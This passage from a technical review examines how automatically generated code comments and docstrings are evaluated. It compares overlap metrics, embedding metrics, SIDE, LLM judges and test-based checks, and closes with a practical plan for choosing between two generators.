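The experiment that timed 22 students as they fixed bugs was more favourable to the metrics, but it only tested whether they could rank averages for comments that differed greatly in quality. Stapleton and colleagues set a harder test by comparing the scores of single summaries with individual answers.

### What programmers want from a comment

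Hu, Xia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 professionals for *Practitioners' Expectations on Automated Code Comment Generation*, then surveyed 720 developers and other software workers in 26 countries. They also reviewed 25 research papers on comment generators, 17 of which dealt with whole methods. The table shows how strongly respondents agreed that a method's comment should contain each kind of information, and how many of the 17 papers tried to generate it. The last column is a judgement about what a typical one-sentence reference comment has room for.

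| Information | Agreement (1 to 5) | Papers | Can a one-sentence reference reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method does | 4.36 | 14 | Yes, if the wording is similar |
| How to use it | 4.24 | 2 | Rarely |
| Inputs and outputs | 4.20 | 2 | Partly, since it may give the result but seldom every input |
| Why it exists | 3.81 | 3 | Rarely |
| Example cases | 3.76 | 1 | Almost never |
| How it works inside | 3.44 | 4 | Only if the developer chose to mention it |

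A one-sentence reference suits the first row but little else. Some datasets make this worse by keeping only the first sentence of a Java comment, even when the developer went on to explain how to use the method. Most of the tools in the review generated a single line, but most respondents wanted two or three lines.

The survey did not list edge cases as a separate item for methods. The closest item was warnings, such as a note not to pass in a certain type of value, which respondents rated 4.04 for comments on single statements. A warning can prevent a bug, but it does not raise a BLEU, ROUGE or chrF score if the reference leaves it out.

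Respondents also wanted comments to stay current. Forty-seven percent called outdated comments a frequent problem, and one professional in Kruse and colleagues' experiment asked for a tool that would flag outdated generated comments. An overlap score cannot flag them, because it stays the same if the code changes but the generated comment and the reference do not.

The most common complaints in the survey were missing comments (69 percent) and generic ones (62 percent), while only 16 percent complained of comments that were too long. This is compatible with the dislike of long prose in the GPT-4 experiment, because the survey concerned comments written by people, which are usually short, whereas an LLM can easily produce several paragraphs about a two-line function.

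Sridhara, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2024) give real examples of useful additions in *Icing on the Cake*, a study of Java comments at the telecom company Ericsson. One reference was "Remove the specified node from the tree". The LLM wrote "Removes a node from the tree while maintaining balance", and the code does rebalance the tree. ROUGE-L gives this summary 0.50, but would give it 0.62 without "while maintaining balance". The metric therefore penalises the only information a reader could not have guessed from the method's name, `remove`.

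Another of their examples is less convincing. In a comment on a validation method, the developer warned that it throws an exception if a shape is invalid. The LLM listed the values the method checks but left out the exception. Sridhara and colleagues considered the LLM's version more informative. But someone calling the method may need to know about the exception more than about the individual checks, so a lower overlap score would be fair.

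### What practitioners think of the metrics

Hu, Xia and colleagues also asked how people should evaluate comment generators. Respondents cared most about how much a comment adds to what a quick look at the code already shows (4.27 out of 5 on average), followed by conciseness (4.22) and content adequacy (4.21). Shared n-grams with a human-written comment came last of six criteria, at 3.74. Of the 25 papers in the review, 16 measured shared n-grams and none measured the added information.

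The authors describe n-gram overlap as "not preferred by a large majority of our respondents", but their figures show milder scepticism, with 63 percent agreeing that it was a suitable criterion. Support rose to 76 percent for similarity to human-written comments in general. However, respondents may have been picturing good comments, so their support may not extend to similarity to the comments actually in a repository. Only 37 percent said that their projects contained many high-quality comments.

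These opinions also predate the wide use of LLMs. Only three of the 16 interviewees had used any tool to produce comments or documentation, and those tools mostly filled in templates. One respondent objected that a program would need artificial intelligence to explain why code exists. Others thought that comments restating the code in English were redundant, or worried that developers would leave wrong comments uncorrected. BLEU, ROUGE and chrF cannot check whether a comment is redundant or wrong.

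Company researchers still use these metrics. Sridhara and colleagues compared prompts on 100 methods from an Ericsson project using eight similarity scores, including versions of BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, without human ratings. The highest-scoring prompt simply limited the LLM to 20 words, which the team chose after looking at the length of the project's existing comments. With Llama 2, this raised METEOR from 0.07 to 0.24 and one version of BLEU from 0.03 to 0.09. Matching the references' length would raise these scores whether or not developers found the comments more useful, though they might well prefer the shorter comments, as they did in the GPT-4 experiment.

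### A telecom case study without human scores

In *Hierarchical Repository-Level Code Summarization for Business Applications Using Local LLMs*, Dhulshette, Shah and Kulkarni (2025) tested how well three LLMs explained the business purpose of code in a public Java project for telecom billing and customer management. GPT-4 wrote the reference summaries with feedback from subject experts, so BLEU and ROUGE-L measured similarity to another LLM's text rather than to the usual developer comments.

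The team tried a general prompt, a prompt with fixed fields such as inputs and side effects, and the same prompt with one worked example. An LLM judge scored the results from 0 to 1. These are the averages over the three models for summaries of single functions:

| Prompt | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Correctness (judge) | Completeness (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5.3 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Fixed fields | 11.2 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
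| Fixed fields and an example | 19.7 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Adding the fields improved every score. Adding the example raised BLEU by another 8.5 points but barely changed the judge's scores. The example probably helped the models match the references' layout and phrasing more than it improved the content.

Farjana and colleagues report that the judge's scores in this study correlated much more weakly with BLEU and ROUGE than with semantic metrics. The study's own paper contains no such correlations, and its published averages do not show this pattern. Calculated from those averages across the nine combinations of model and prompt, the Spearman correlation with the judge's correctness score is 0.85 for BLEU, 0.77 for ROUGE-L and 0.76 for BERTScore. Nine averages are too few to rank the metrics, and the large effect of the prompts accounts for much of the agreement. Still, the study is not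 good evidence that BLEU agrees poorly with an LLM judge.

The study by Dhulshette and colleagues also doesn't show whether BLEU and ROUGE agree with people's judgments. Three developers with telecom experience reviewed summaries of whole packages (groups of related files) and found them highly informative, but the study published no scores from these reviews and no BLEU or ROUGE scores for the same summaries. The judge may not be independent of the references, since Farjana and colleagues list it as GPT-4, the model that wrote them.

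In the study's most concrete human check, the researchers had Llama 3.2 summarise whole files and counted by hand what the summaries left out. Llama 3.2 omitted about 11 percent of the functions and 24 percent of the variables. GPT-4 omitted 9 percent of the functions and 11 percent of the variables. A developer looking for one of those functions would immediately notice it was missing, but a file-level BLEU score could not show which function the summary had omitted.

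## What can be used in place of these metrics, or beside them?

The alternatives to overlap metrics differ mainly in what they compare the generated text with. Embedding metrics still compare it with a reference text, while SIDE and most LLM judges compare it with the code. A few stricter checks run the code or look up names in it.

### Embedding metrics

BERTScore gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. A neural network such as BERT assigns each word, or piece of a word, a vector that depends on the sentence around it. BERTScore matches each word in the candidate to the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Matching each reference word to the most similar candidate word gives the recall, and an F-score combines the two. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024) work through an example in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code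 Summarization?* Two candidate words have best matches of 0.87 and 0.93, so precision is 0.90. Three reference words have best matches of 0.87, 0.48 and 0.93, so recall is 0.76 and BERTScore is 0.82.

SentenceBERT compares whole texts instead of individual words. It can match paraphrases whose words don't correspond one to one, but it doesn't show which word lowered the score.

Both metrics are weak at detecting false statements. In "Returns True if the entry is not older than limit milliseconds", only one of the eleven words has no counterpart in the correct docstring, so BERTScore's average hardly changes. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) labelled 141 GPT-3.5 comments as accurate or inaccurate and found no significant difference between the two groups in SentenceBERT (p = 0.18) or BLEU (p = 0.39) scores.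 A sample of 141 could be too small to reveal a weak relationship. But Bae and colleagues, who planted errors in long summaries, found that SentenceBERT's Spearman correlation with factual consistency was also low, at 0.04 for Python and 0.23 for Java.

An embedding metric therefore improves on BLEU with little extra effort when the references are good and the main problem is paraphrase. Often, though, there is no reference. *DocAgent* (Yang, Simoulin and colleagues, 2025) examined 164 popular Python repositories created in 2025 and found documentation for only 27 percent of the functions, classes and methods.

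### SIDE, a metric trained on code and comments

Mastropaolo, Di Penta and colleagues (2023) introduced SIDE in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques*, a metric that scores a summary against the code without needing a reference summary. They trained a network on about 165,000 Java methods, each paired with its developer's summary and an unsuitable one. They usually took the unsuitable summary from another method chosen at random. For about 15 percent of the methods, they also used comments from inside the method as unsuitable summaries, because these described less than a quarter of its statements.

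This kind of training is called contrastive learning. If d is the distance between two vectors and m is a fixed margin, the network learns by reducing

loss = max(0, d(code, suitable) − d(code, unsuitable) + m)

The loss reaches zero once the suitable summary is closer to the code than the unsuitable one by at least m. SIDE's score is then the cosine similarity between the code's vector and the summary's, which ranges from −1 to 1.

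Mastropaolo and colleagues compared SIDE and other metrics with 5,201 ratings from Roy and colleagues' dataset. They rescaled every metric to the range of the ratings and fitted a regression that predicts a rating from ten metrics. For content adequacy, SIDE had the highest odds ratio, at 1.63. If a summary has an even chance of a rating above 3, one more point of SIDE on the rescaled range raises that chance to about 62 percent when the other metrics stay the same. SIDE also had the highest odds ratio for conciseness, fluency and overall quality.

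The metric c_coeff came second. It is just the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the code, allowing for one changed letter. Its odds ratio for content adequacy was 1.37, but the two metrics' test statistics were close (13.3 for SIDE and 12.4 for c_coeff). Much of SIDE's advantage over the reference-based metrics may therefore come simply from comparing the summary with the code. Robinson and Kummerfeld later found that SIDE's plain correlation with overall quality in the same dataset was only slightly higher than SentenceBERT's.

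SIDE is most useful when the reference is poor. In one case, the reference was only a developer's comment that the method was not yet documented. People gave the generated description 0.88 out of 1 and SIDE gave it 0.91, while the reference-based metrics scored it low. But SIDE also gave 0.87 to a correct summary that people considered too generic.

SIDE may also miss a single false word in an otherwise good summary, because its training data had no such examples. The unsuitable summaries in that data either belonged to other methods or covered too little of the code. On Bae and colleagues' long summaries, SIDE's Spearman correlation with factual consistency was −0.06 for Python and 0.02 for Java. They attribute this to its training on short summaries.

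SIDE was trained only on Java, which may also explain the Python result. *Not All Tokens Matter* reports that SIDE doesn't generalize to other languages without retraining, and trains a separate Python version. A team that runs the original SIDE on Python docstrings shouldn't rely on its scores.

### LLM judges

Wu and colleagues' method, CODERPE, prompts GPT-4 to act as a code reviewer, the code's original author, a code editor or a systems analyst. In each role, the model rates coherence, consistency with the code, fluency and relevance from 0 to 4, one quality at a time, after seeing four rated examples. They tested it on 300 summaries of Java methods by five pre-LLM systems, which fifteen people had rated. These are the Spearman correlations, with CODERPE in the role of code reviewer:

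| Method | Average of four qualities | Consistency with the code |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-NCS | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| BLEU-CN | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| BLEU-DM, BLEU-RC and BLEU-FC | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| METEOR | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| BLEU-DC | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| CODERPE without the reference | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CODERPE with the reference | 0.82 | 0.83 |

BERTScore performs about as well as BLEU-DC and much better than BLEU-NCS, so whether an embedding metric beats BLEU can depend on the version of BLEU.

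CODERPE is well ahead of both, but the roles probably contributed little. The four roles' averages without a reference were all between 0.80 and 0.82, and CODERPE and a simple LLM judge both had a correlation of 0.41 on Bae and colleagues' Python summaries. Wu and colleagues' summaries were also easier to judge, because some were nearly gibberish, such as "unmarks one create particular token data data data set for request".

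Wu and colleagues describe a case where an LLM judge mistakenly gave a summary full marks for consistency. The summarized method called two others, `po` and `pln`, and the summary stated that it prints an object followed by a new line. The prompt didn't include the code for `po` and `pln` or anything else that confirmed what they do. A judge given only one function can't verify claims that depend on the rest of the project.

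Bae and colleagues' judge, ReFEree, is meant to fix this by first looking up the code that a function depends on. It then checks each sentence of the summary for four kinds of error: wrong names, wrong types, wrong behaviour and irrelevant content. The score is the proportion of checks that the summary passes. Its Spearman correlations were 0.49 for Python and 0.50 for Java, compared with 0.43 and 0.46 without the extra code. The test favoured ReFEree, because the researchers had planted the same four kinds of error that it checks for. The averaging can also hide a serious mistake. A five-sentence summary gets 20 checks, so it still scores 0.9 if one sentence fails two of them.

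Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, tested a judge called SWE-Judge on the content adequacy ratings in Roy and colleagues' dataset. SWE-Judge combines several prompts for GPT-4o mini, using ten human-rated examples to select the combination. Its Kendall correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.31 for a one-line prompt to the same model, 0.24 for SIDE, 0.22 for BERTScore, 0.19 for chrF++, 0.18 for ROUGE-L and 0.14 for BLEU. Direct evidence on chrF++ for single summaries is rare. Here chrF++ did slightly better than the other overlap metrics but, ignoring ties, ordered only about 60 percent of pairs of summaries the same way people did.

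SWE-Judge agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.05 versus 0.16). Zhou and colleagues concluded that it can't yet replace people in judging code summaries. When it used all the prompts together, instead of using the ten examples to choose among them, it did no better than the one-line prompt.

Adding more LLM judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs write tutorials for PyMedPhys, a medical physics library. Four other LLMs rated the tutorials on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and the quality of diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.68 out of 5 and Llama 4 Scout last with 2.70. The judges largely agreed on the ranking, but they came from the same four model families as the writers, and no people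 rated the tutorials, so the agreement could reflect either quality or shared preferences.

The final scores also depend on arbitrary choices. A tutorial's score is multiplied by 1.2 if its sections average 190 words, but by 1 if they average 210. The formula treats a high hallucination score as bad, while the discussion of the results treats it as good. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which model writes the best documentation, and it provides little information about docstrings.

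Newer models haven't removed the need for human ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, a Gemini model and two multi-agent judges. Studies often compare a judge's agreement with pooled human ratings to the agreement between individual people, which makes the judge look better because pooled ratings are steadier. The paper therefore adds a matched human baseline, in which a person takes the judge's place. On disputed commit messages with low ratings for explaining why a change was made, the three newest models reached alphas of 0.50 to 0.56, above the 0.40 between individual people but below the matched baseline of 0.57. On disputed Python summaries with low content adequacy, the judges also seemed to outperform people, but so did a person in the judge's place.

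*Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes LLM judges for code as promising but fragile, because their decisions depend on the model, the task format and the prompt. Bae and colleagues measured how prompt wording affects G-Eval, a widely used LLM judge. Agreement between its ratings under three wordings was 0.68 for Python and 0.40 for Java. When only the random seed changed, agreement was 0.81 for Python and 0.71 for Java. Asking the judge for reasons doesn't reliably help. In Wu and colleagues' tests with an older model, asking for an explanation after the rating lowered the average correlation from 0.72 to 0.68.

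Two further biases matter when a team compares systems. In Robinson and Kummerfeld's test, Claude favoured its own summaries, and in Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o usually changed its verdict when the two summaries swapped places. Rating each summary separately removes the effect of order but not a model's preference for its own summaries.

*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) describes a more modest use of LLM judges at the software company Infosys. Several models summarise the same code, and an LLM compares the summaries in pairs. Developers can use disagreement to decide which summaries to check first. Agreement is less informative, because several models could make the same wrong guess about a method like `pln`.

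### Tests and name checks

Kang and colleagues check a comment by turning it into tests. An LLM receives the comment and the method's name and arguments, but not its body, and lists claims of the form "when this happens, the method does that". It then writes three tests for each claim, using the project's existing tests as a guide, and a program runs them on the real code.

For example, a docstring for `is_stale` might give the limit in seconds when the code uses milliseconds. This docstring scored 88 on BLEU, but a test could reveal the error. If the limit is 3 and an entry is two seconds old, the function should return False according to the docstring. The code compares 2,000 with 3 and returns True, so the test fails.

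A comment's score is the number of tests it passes minus w times the number it fails. The best results came with w above 10, because one false statement makes a comment inaccurate no matter how many true ones it contains. The score ranked an accurate comment above an inaccurate one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result excludes comments whose only errors were about the developer's intent or nonexistent code, because the tests can't be expected to catch those errors.

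At one threshold, the method removed 46 percent of the inaccurate comments and kept 72 percent of the accurate ones. If 30 of 100 comments were inaccurate, it would discard about 14 of them along with 20 accurate ones, and 24 percent of the remaining comments would still be inaccurate. That is too unreliable for automatic deletion, but a failed test gives a reviewer something specific to check. For example, according to one comment, a method would return null for an unknown column, but the test showed that it throws an exception.

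Some tests fail for other reasons. One needed a data file that didn't exist, and another tested the LLM's invented claim that a deprecated method has no effect. A vague docstring such as "Returns True if the entry is stale" may pass because it makes no claim precise enough to test. The tests compare the comment with what the code does now, so a correct description of the intended behaviour will fail if the code has a bug.

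DocAgent, a documentation generator from Meta, includes a simpler check. An LLM lists the project-specific functions, classes and attributes that a docstring mentions, and a program looks them up in a map of the project. The existence ratio is the number of names found divided by the number listed. The check would catch one of the errors that Kang and colleagues found, a comment that referred to a nonexistent `addOption` method. It wouldn't catch a false statement about a method that does exist, and it can't assess a docstring that mentions no project-specific names.

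Yang and colleagues report ratios of 95.7 percent for DocAgent with GPT-4o mini and 61.1 percent for the same model given only the code snippet. The counts in the same table don't match these percentages. For the snippet-only run, the table lists 366 verified names but only 347 extracted ones, which is impossible if the labels are right. The gap between the two ratios is plausible, because DocAgent can look up other parts of the project, but the exact figures are doubtful.

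DocAgent's evaluation also checks completeness. A program works out which sections a docstring needs, such as arguments, return value and exceptions, and calculates the proportion present. This reliably finds missing sections, but not sections that are present and uninformative. With CodeLlama, DocAgent scored 0.95 for completeness but only 2.35 out of 5 for helpfulness, which GPT-4o rated. With GPT-4o mini, it scored slightly lower for completeness (0.93) but much higher for helpfulness (3.88).

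*Remember Your Trace* (2026) proposes a more demanding test of whether the documentation contains enough information to recreate code that works in the project. This would expose omissions that the other checks miss, but it could also reward implementation details that someone who only wants to call the function doesn't need.

### A plan for comparing two generators

Suppose a team wants to choose between generators A and B for a Python project with 2,000 functions. It should first decide what the docstrings are for. If most readers will call the functions without opening the code, the main question could be "Does this docstring tell you what you need to use the function correctly?", answered on a scale with a description for each point. Accuracy should have its own question, because a docstring can be helpful in most respects and still contain a dangerous error.

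The team should set aside 50 functions for trying out prompts and judges. Choosing a judge's prompt on the final test data would make the judge look better than it is. From the rest, it should draw 200 functions at random for human rating, spread across files and function lengths, and remove near-duplicates. Both generators should document the same functions, so that differences in difficulty affect them equally. If the difference between A's and B's ratings for a function has a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference is

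±1.96 × 1/√200 ≈ ±0.14

With only 50 functions it would be ±0.28, which could hide a worthwhile improvement.

Three programmers should rate each docstring with the code in view, in random order and without knowing which generator wrote it. At two minutes each, the 1,200 ratings would take about 40 hours. Adding the original docstrings for 50 of the functions, also unlabelled, would take another five hours and show whether the originals are good enough to serve as references. Sun and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that they are.

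Name and section checks are quick enough to run on all 2,000 functions. Tests derived from the docstrings are worth running where the project already has a working test suite. A person should confirm each failure before it counts as an error. The team can also have people inspect docstrings that fail a check or that the judges disagree on, but it should keep those ratings out of the main average because those docstrings weren't chosen at random.

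An LLM judge can extend the comparison to all 2,000 functions. It should come from a different model family than either generator and rate each docstring separately, three times. Wu and colleagues found that averaging several ratings generally brought a judge's scores closer to people's. The 200 human-rated functions can then be used to check whether the judge is biased towards one generator. Suppose the judge puts B ahead by 0.30 points on all the functions and by 0.28 on the 200, but people put A ahead by 0.10 on the 200. The judge is biased towards B by 0.38 points relative to the human ratings, so the corrected result for all the functions is 0.30 − 0.38 = −0.08, a small lead for A. The correction is only as precise as the human-rated sample, so a lead of 0.08 is too small to settle the choice.

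The report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat each measurement:

| Measure | What to publish with it |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | Questions and scales, number of raters, Krippendorff's alpha, average difference with its confidence interval |
| LLM judge | Exact model version, full prompt, temperature, number of runs, difference from human ratings for each generator |
| Tests from docstrings | Share of docstrings with at least one test that runs, number of failures, number that a person confirmed |
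| Name and section checks | Names listed and found, docstrings that mention no names, rules for required sections |
| chrF and BLEU | SacreBLEU signature, source and quality of the references, median length of each generator's docstrings |
| ROUGE-L | Program and version, recall or F-score, value of β, stemming |

The overlap scores belong in this report mainly so that readers can compare it with earlier work. They shouldn't be the basis for choosing between A and B, because even a lead above Roy and colleagues' 2-point threshold could mean only that one generator's wording is closer to that of the old docstrings.

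Overlap is more useful after the team has chosen a generator. When the developer releases a new version, the team can run it on functions whose code hasn't changed and use the old version's docstrings as references. It should first run the old version twice to see how much the wording varies without an update. If two runs of the old version have a median chrF of 80 against each other and the new version has 55 against the old one, the update has changed the output considerably. The score doesn't show whether the change is an improvement, so the team should read the new docstrings, starting with those that have the lowest scores.

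Checking text against a fixed template is another good use of these metrics, because the wording is then part of the requirement. A company might want the documentation of every deprecated function to include the sentence "Deprecated since version 2.1. Use `load_all` instead", with the correct version and function name. A generator that ignores the template would get a low chrF score against the expected sentence. A wrong version number would barely lower the score, so a program should check the version and the function name separately for an exact match.
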